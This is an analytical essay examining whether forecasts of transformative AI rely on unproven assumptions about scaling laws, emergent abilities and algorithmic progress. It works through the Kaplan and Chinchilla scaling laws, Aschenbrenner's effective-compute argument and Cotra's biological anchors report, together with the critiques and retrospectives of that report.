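# Do forecasts of transformative AI rest on unproven assumptions about scaling and new architectures?

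## What the forecasts claim and what they assume

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of the best-known forecasts of its arrival start from the observation that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have improved in a regular way as developers trained larger ones on more text with more computing power. Forecasters extend that trend to estimate a date. Sceptics reply that the trend may stop, may not lead to general ability, or will need inventions nobody has made yet.

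*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters chose different measures of such a change, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour.

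Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system's capabilities rather than their consequences, and the term has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, proposed a stricter threshold in 2024: a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which Sarma and colleagues describe inconsistently. In their summary, the term means machines that outperform humans at every task. In their chapter on definitions, it means machines that carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

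The dates they collect show how much hangs on such choices.

| What people dated | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (median of surveyed AI researchers) | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Full automation of labour (median of surveyed AI researchers) | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| AGI by the criteria of Metaculus, a forecasting website | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) |

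In the 2023 survey, the median dates for two targets that sound nearly alike were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues read the later target as including deployment in the economy as well as ability, which would explain part of the gap. Rewording the question under the same definition moved answers by another ten to fifteen years. Metaculus has to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes its dates earlier. The forecasts in all three rows moved earlier, and that shared direction is better evidence than any single date.

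A forecast can also predict when a capable system will first exist in a laboratory, when people will use it widely, or when it will show up in productivity and employment figures. The gains from electrification in American manufacturing lagged its adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

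### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The remaining error is called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

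Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models since, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve with model size, with data and with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), provided the other factors were not holding it back. The internal proportions of the network hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could vary fortyfold with only a slight effect. For compute, spent in the most efficient way, the fitted law was

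$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and *C*₀ a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. A formula of this kind is a power law: each multiplication of the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

Because the exponent is only 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 20, or about a million, times the compute. This figure is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Before correcting for the size of the batches in which the models processed their data, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.057, which lowers the required increase to about 190,000 times. Sarma and colleagues report that compute for frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold every year since 2010. At that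 pace, a million-fold increase takes eight to ten years, if chips, electricity and money allow it.

The loss cannot keep falling forever, because natural language is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would make some error. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations contradict each other at larger amounts of compute. Their recipe put most new compute into larger models and little into more data. With so little added data, the loss could eventually fall no faster than compute to the power −0.03, but their compute law has it falling as compute to the power −0.05. Beyond the point where the two curves cross, the compute law predicts lower losses than the data could support. They estimated that the curves cross at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier.

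Developers reached roughly that scale within two years. DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. At this scale, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while the new rule makes each about 3.2 times larger. Part of the error arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for all models, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to.

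To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues spent Gopher's compute budget on a model a quarter of its size, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, where Gopher had 300 billion. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks. They also fitted a formula with a floor in it:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third the penalty for finite training. The 1.69 is irreducible: it estimates the entropy of text, the error that the ideal predictor would still make. (*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-estimated these numbers from a partial reconstruction of the data; the shape of the formula matters more here than its decimals.)

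With Chinchilla's own figures, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. No amount of compute could halve that, because the 1.69 is a floor that scaling doesn't lower. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between size and data, reduces the loss to 1.86, a drop of 4%, compared with 11% under the older law. The part of the loss above the floor, however, shrinks by 29%. How strong the effect of scaling looks therefore depends on whether loss is measured from zero or from the floor, and the floor is itself an estimate.

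### From loss to ability

Forecasts of transformative AI are about what systems can do, so they need a second relation that connects a model's loss to its capabilities.

Two models with similar losses can differ clearly in performance, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's size and data, within 3% of Chinchilla's. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% on Gopher. The formula could not have predicted that score, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have no bearing on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, comparing the loss to the aggregate growth of an economy, which is smooth and does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

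The question became disputed two years later, when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models failed and large ones succeeded. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict them. This was encouraging for forecasters because more scaling might bring abilities that nobody foresaw, but it also meant that nobody could say which abilities would appear or when.

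Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose the answer to a sum is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time solves about one sum in a thousand. At 80% per token it solves about one in nine, and at 95% about six in ten. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its score rises sharply from near zero. Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they replotted published results with continuous measures. They also allowed that some genuine discontinuities could exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts.

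Later experiments found cases of emergence that persist under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues took snapshots of models during training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark. They scored the answers by accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. On all three, performance improved only after the training loss dropped below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers scored each answer by its worst token, which is a continuous measure, and the models still fell into separate clusters, so that at the same scale some had learned the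 skill and others had not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others.

If Schaeffer and his co-authors are right, abilities improve smoothly with scale, which makes them easier to predict and sudden leaps less likely. If Du and colleagues are right, forecasters should extrapolate the loss, but they cannot tell what loss an ability requires until some model has reached it. A scaling law can then predict when models will reach a given loss, but not when they will gain an ability that no model has yet shown.

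### Three premises and a forecast that needs them all

A forecast that runs from scaling to transformation needs some mixture of three assumptions:

- The continuation premise: scaling will remain possible and will keep improving models at about the past rate. This covers the supply of compute and data as well as the shape of the curve.
- The sufficiency premise: what scaling improves leads to the abilities the forecast is about.
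- The innovation premise: new methods or architectures (network designs) will arrive at the rate the forecast needs.

These premises can fail separately. The loss might keep falling for a decade without producing a competent AI scientist. Or scaling might stall and a new method replace it, in which case the forecast could come true even though the continuation premise was false.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on all of them in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, added about another half. Together, they increased what he called effective compute tenfold every year. He also expected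 gains from "unhobbling", or techniques that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, room to reason step by step before answering, and access to tools.

Aschenbrenner (2024) compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school pupil. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the increase in effective compute between the two models at five orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner argues that another increase of similar size by 2027 would produce systems comparable to expert humans and able to automate a wide range of cognitive jobs. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter that contains his calculation, allows for three to six further orders of magnitude.

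At one order of magnitude a year from the spring of 2023, a second step of five orders of magnitude is complete in 2028, close to his date. If algorithmic progress runs at half the assumed rate, the same step takes until late 2029. If it stops altogether and only compute grows, the step takes until 2033. Errors in the growth rates therefore shift the date by years rather than decades, which strengthens the argument. A sceptic arguing for 2060 by disputing the continuation premise has to claim that growth in both compute and algorithms will nearly stop.

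The sufficiency premise assumes that equal steps in compute produce equal steps in schooling, which is an inference from a single earlier step. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, four more orders of magnitude of compute lower the loss by 37%. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, starting from Chinchilla, they lower it by about 10%, though that is three quarters of the loss above the formula's irreducible minimum. Neither figure can be converted into school years, and "preschooler" and "high-school pupil" are impressions, though perhaps apt ones. The earlier step did happen, with the same kind of model and much the same methods, which supports the inference. But a model can pass examinations at a pupil's level and still fail at things any pupil can do, so comparing models to pupils of different ages may measure the wrong quality.

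The forecast depends on innovation in two ways. The half order of magnitude from algorithms assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements as often as before. Because developers might run short of fresh text, the forecast may also require a larger advance than the usual improvements. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the chapter that limits on data, and the breakthroughs needed to get round them, are a significant source of uncertainty. His forecast is still unresolved because 2027 has not come.

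### The dispute over scaling

Sarma and colleagues treat whether scaling up existing methods will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Their review synthesises other people's work and includes no experiments of its own. Language models wrote most of the text, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it. The review is useful because it states each side in terms its adherents would recognise.

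Those who expect scaling to suffice point out that the scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that there is no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular scale. They add that if text runs short, developers can generate synthetic data or train more efficiently. They take the breadth of what models can do as a sign that the models are learning something general, and conclude that the remaining work is carrying out the scaling, with modest improvements along the way. The review's example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

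The other camp holds a wider range of views. The most moderate researchers in it think that deep learning needs a few specific additions, such as a better architecture or the integration of symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, goes further and holds that models trained to predict text lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that fluent language need not involve understanding, and introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". In the most radical version of this position, present systems could not even invent the architecture that would succeed them. That claim directly challenges the innovation premise, since some forecasters expect AI to do the inventing.

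The forecast dates follow from these positions. Those who think scaling is enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, those who think targeted innovations are also needed expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has a ceiling expect it in the 2050s or later. Changing one's mind about whether scaling is enough therefore moves the expected date by ten to thirty years, several times as much as a plausible error in the growth rates would move Aschenbrenner's date.

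Both sides' opening arguments are weaker than they sound. Proponents are right that there is no principled reason for the scaling laws to fail, but no established principle explains their success either, so the point supports agnosticism about where the laws end more than confidence that they will continue. Sceptics often cite failures of particular models. The review mentions work from 2024 in which models stumbled on altered versions of problems they could otherwise solve. Such results count against scaling only if we assume that larger or differently trained models will fail in the same way, which is also an extrapolation.

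Sarma and colleagues argue that the behaviour of models trained at a cost of ten billion dollars or more would settle the matter. Both sides expect those models to score higher on existing benchmarks, so the test is whether the gains carry over to new kinds of problem, to reasoning about cause and effect, and to long tasks with many steps. If they do, the case for scaling becomes much stronger, whereas brittle performance on these tasks would strengthen the case that an ingredient is missing. The proposal is sensible, but, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a reliable way to tell real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples. The proposal also doesn't set a score at which either side would have to concede, so both could claim the same result as support.

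### What "unproven" can mean

Critics call the assumptions behind these forecasts unproven, and the word covers at least three different complaints.

Forecasters extrapolate from scaling laws without a known mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues, who discovered the laws, wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of them, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason loss falls as a power law as unclear. A trend can be useful without a known mechanism. Planners relied successfully for decades on Moore's law, the observed steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But without a mechanism, forecasters have no warning of where the trend will change.

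Another complaint is that nobody has tested the assumption at the scale the forecast needs. The evidence here is less favorable to forecasters, because the formulas become less accurate the further they are extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in their own data, which made projections from very small models disagree with projections from larger ones, but they left it out of their fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that the formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts the higher-compute runs less well when fitted only to the lower-compute ones, with an error that grows with the gap in compute. Only larger training runs can answer this complaint, and developers have strong commercial reasons to pay for them.

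The most serious objection to an assumption is that evidence contradicts it, and people also make this objection more loosely than any other. It is correct in some cases. A power law that runs all the way to zero loss conflicts with the unpredictability of language, and Chinchilla refuted the 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. The objection applies to sceptics too, since anyone who says that every emergent ability is an artefact of the metric has to explain the results of Du and colleagues. But observations of existing models cannot contradict the sufficiency premise, which is about models that do not exist yet. A sceptic who calls it refuted is extrapolating, as the forecaster is.

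## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its error on algorithms

Ajeya Cotra counted orders of magnitude four years before Aschenbrenner did, and at much greater length. She wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages, as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when a developer would be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model (TAI stands for transformative AI). Cotra defined this as a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was 2050.

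The forecast compares the compute needed to train transformative AI with the compute someone could afford to buy. Better algorithms lower the amount needed every year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets raise the amount someone could buy. The forecast date is the year the two amounts meet.

### The compute a transformative model would need

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra reasoned from the human brain, the one known system with general intelligence. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and her central estimate of its computing power was 10¹⁵ operations per second. She multiplied this by ten to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 architectures, which gave 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Neural networks of a given type perform a fairly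 constant number of operations per parameter, and she used that ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

Cotra then calculated the training compute from the formula

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the number of operations per subjective second, *P* the number of parameters, and *KP*^α the number of data points that a model of that size needs. She took α to be about 0.8, so that a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. (The later finding of Hoffmann and colleagues, that data should grow in step with model size, corresponds to an α of 1 and would raise the requirement somewhat.)

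The remaining factor, *H*, is the effective horizon, or how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might wait months. Cotra thought any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her central estimates for the other factors multiply to roughly 10³⁰ operations for each second of horizon.

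She therefore used three versions of the brain-based estimate, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three anchors that give a total by other methods. The weights below come from her report, and the medians are from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
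| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animal nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
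| None | All the anchors are too low | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra discounted the low end of this range because, if a few million dollars' worth of compute were enough, some company would presumably have trained a transformative model already. She ruled out anything below 10²³ operations, about the amount DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. She also reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷ operations. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

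At the high end, she had reasons to think the evolution anchor overestimated the computation needed. By her estimate, our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, so AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. Yet AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the first animals with neurons. Evolution also had to work with noisy signals of fitness and with populations much larger than an efficient search would need.

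The sufficiency premise enters the model through these weights. Cotra gave a 90% probability that the architectures and algorithms of 2020 would produce a transformative model given enough compute, and about 80% that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough. She was open about how much of this was judgement. She thought someone could reasonably put the 80% closer to a third, or raise the final 10%, the probability that all the anchors are too low, to 25%, but she didn't see how anyone could defend raising it to 50%. If all the anchors are too low, the model assumes no transformative AI this century. Raising that probability to 25%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would cut her probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 38%.

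The report averages the anchors, weighting each by Cotra's probability that it describes the training run that works with the least compute. A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of the report, also questioned this averaging, pointing out that if a model had to satisfy all the anchors at once, the right number would be the largest of them.

### From required compute to a date

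According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based the ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

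For algorithms, her main evidence was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Hernandez and Brown. They trained six image-recognition models, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and counted the operations. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the number of operations needed had halved about every 16 months.

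Cotra thought that pace too fast for a transformative model. Many researchers had worked directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody could measure progress towards a model that did not exist. Improvements would have to come as by-products of other work, perhaps on several separate problems. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, or an improvement of roughly 20% to 40% a year. She noted that of the four main components of her model, she had spent the least time on this one.

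Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

A simplified calculation shows how the parts interact. It replaces her probability distributions with single numbers, which are illustrative but close to hers:

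- compute required with 2020 algorithms: 3 × 10³⁴ operations (the medium-horizon anchor)
- price: 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, improving by 32% a year
- largest budget: $1 billion in 2025, growing by 41% a year
- algorithms: improving by 30% a year from 2020

In 2025 the budget buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the requirement with 2020 algorithms is 75 million times that. Five years of progress on algorithms have reduced it by a factor of 3.7, which leaves a gap of about 20 million. Every year after that, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.30, or 2.43. It closes after

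$$\frac{\ln(2.0 \times 10^{7})}{\ln(2.43)} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

which gives 2044. Now suppose that algorithms improve by 200% a year, so that each year's are three times as efficient as the last, and that everything else stays the same. By 2025 they have reduced the requirement by a factor of 243. The remaining gap is about 310,000, it shrinks by a factor of 5.6 every year, and it closes in 2032. Changing this one input moves the date by twelve years.

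| Compute required with 2020 algorithms | Date at 30% a year | Date at 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² (short horizon) | 2038 | 2029 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2044 | 2032 |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 2051 | 2036 |

The short- and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, and most of the report is about disagreements of that kind. This difference shifts the forecast by 13 years at the slower rate of progress and 7 years at the faster one. Cotra had studied the rate of progress less than any other input, but it matters about as much as the input she was most unsure of.

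The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on growth. Her ceiling on spending would delay the 2044 date by about a year and the 2051 date by about five. She also limited the total gain from algorithms to between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, but the 2032 date requires a gain of almost six. With a limit of five, that date becomes 2036, and the change of rate moves the date by eight years instead of twelve.

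### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply about bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and the founder of the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He thought that the amount of computation used by brains or evolution can't reliably predict how much an engineered system will need, because that depends on a design nobody knows yet. He also expected a change of paradigm before the forecast date. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, but a steady annual percentage improvement in the methods of 1900 would describe that change poorly. In his view, biological estimates would still put AI decades away shortly before it arrived, so they are no guide to the date.

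Yudkowsky offered no rival model and few numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, found a bet, not entirely serious, in which Yudkowsky had given an economist even odds on 2030. Yudkowsky expected an earlier date than Cotra did because of the same argument, that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers looking for something better would probably find it sooner.

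Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions the report does not make about how transformative AI would come about. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that sceptics had raised but still found the method useful as a soft upper bound. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a crude route to transformative AI, so if that route becomes affordable around 2050, a better method can only bring the date forward.

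This reply answers the objection about paradigm shifts, because the bound would hold even if one happened. But it still depends on the sufficiency and continuation premises, because at least one of the anchors must be high enough and compute must keep growing. It also defends only the upper bound, which doesn't show how likely an early date is. The report estimated that probability too, at about 8% for 2030. If transformative AI arrives before then, the bound will have held, but the 8% estimate will look too low.

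### How the inputs fared

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, partly because she corrected her estimate of hardware prices. She had based the original estimate on the price of renting an older chip. Its successor was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. These corrections raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. In the illustrative calculation, they bring the date forward by only two and a half years, so most of the ten-year shift came from her other assumptions. However, she had become a little more doubtful that anyone would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025, because technology stocks had fallen.

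In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar replaced those inputs with the superforecasters' median answers. The model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, spending to double every 8.4 years, and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Cotra had used 2.5 years for both the doubling and the halving. The difference in spending forecasts was the biggest cause of the later median.

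These more sceptical inputs soon proved inaccurate. By 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024. Compute was also already cheaper than they or Cotra had predicted for 2024 and 2025, although Cotra's revised figure was closer. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but their question was about image classification and covered only the years to 2030.

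The superforecasters were even more sceptical when asked about transformative AI directly. They gave it a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, defining it as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. Their doubts must therefore have come mostly from something other than chips and budgets, perhaps the sufficiency premise or the demanding definition.

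Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Alexander, checks the forecast's inputs against several more years of data. He takes his figures from a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which relies on Epoch AI's estimates. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, with more compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. Alexander judges that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but left out the growing length of training runs. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but it grew 200% a year.

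Using the observed rates changes the result of the simplified calculation considerably. With faster algorithms alone, the date was 2032. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms stay at 30%, the date is 2036, but compute would have to keep growing at that rate for eleven more years, to more than a million times its 2025 level. With both changes, the date is 2030. Crox got the same year when he put Epoch AI's figures into a more elaborate model by Tom Davidson, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson made progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending, whereas Cotra assumed steady rates. His original median was 2043.

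Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard, and matching a model from 2012 was easy. This explains part of the error, but Cotra's adjustment also contributed. If she had kept the 16-month halving time, which is 68% a year, the simplified calculation would give 2039. Lengthening it accounts for about five of the twelve years, and the difference between Hernandez and Brown's rate and the recent one accounts for the other seven. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated a halving time of nine months, also for computer vision, from a larger body of historical results, so the use of image recognition does not by itself explain the error.

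Two critics had noticed the weakness in the algorithmic forecast early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. He mainly criticised the reliance on Moore's law, which has not turned out to be the problem, but he mentioned the algorithmic forecast in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and for algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions.

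Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions have held up and that one error made the forecast wrong. The evidence supports her assumptions about growth rates. It cannot yet support the anchors, because no transformative model exists whose training compute could be compared with them. The corrected model gives 2030, which agrees with other recent forecasts, many of which rely on the same trends.

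His argument about horizons is weaker. He rules out the short-horizon anchor, which is measured in seconds, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon is how long training must wait for feedback, and a model might learn to do long tasks from quick feedback. She listed this possibility among her reasons for giving the short-horizon anchor a 20% weight. If anything, the anchor is supported by the progress of models trained largely to predict the next token, a horizon of about a second, although developers have since added training on longer tasks.

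Yudkowsky's defenders rejected the retrospective's verdict, arguing that letting models compute for longer before answering was the kind of shift he had warned about. It sped up progress even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, while earlier generations had used about a hundred times their predecessor's. The defenders also objected to Alexander's argument that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that the median hardly changes without them. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms that have little to do with how human intelligence arose. They said that a method that produces such an estimate also makes the middle estimates suspect. They thought forecasts should be judged by their accuracy, and that Yudkowsky had been more accurate.

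The point about nematodes is fair, since two outlandish numbers can cancel and leave us knowing nothing about the number between them. The case is less clear on paradigm shifts, because Yudkowsky never specified how large a change would count. Alexander regards longer thinking as a kink in a trend, and others replied to the defenders that its cost rises too quickly for it to replace scaling. It is also too early to say who was right, because Cotra's and Yudkowsky's dates are both in the future. So far, other forecasters have moved closer to Yudkowsky's date.

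### What algorithmic progress consists of

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. Hernandez and Brown measured such gains by experiment, for a fixed and modest goal. Ho and colleagues (2024) instead analysed published results from hundreds of language models. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. This rate is close to the one Alexander used against Cotra. It is open to dispute because the newer models in such a dataset are also larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the total gain by about a factor of ten.

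Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters in training), the learning-rate schedule, the normalisation of signals inside the network, the way it encodes word order and the functions in its artificial neurons. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

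The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the earlier type of language model that reads text one token after another, but the measured figure was 7.9. Other studies provide estimates for improvements that the experiments did not cover: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by these factors gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' result is 290 times larger.

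Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and compared how the loss fell with compute. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a more demanding level 29 times as much. The two architectures follow power laws with different exponents. If the loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −*a* for the LSTM and −*b* for the transformer, and *b* is larger, then the gain from switching grows as

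$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

where *C* is the compute spent on the LSTM. No single number describes how much better the transformer is, because the answer depends on how much compute the developer has. By contrast, a transformer with most of its post-2017 improvements removed had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so those refinements were worth about the same at every scale in the experiment.

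The move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had, gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. The remaining improvements give a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. This reconstruction differs from the estimate of Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the new division of compute brings the total to 88%.

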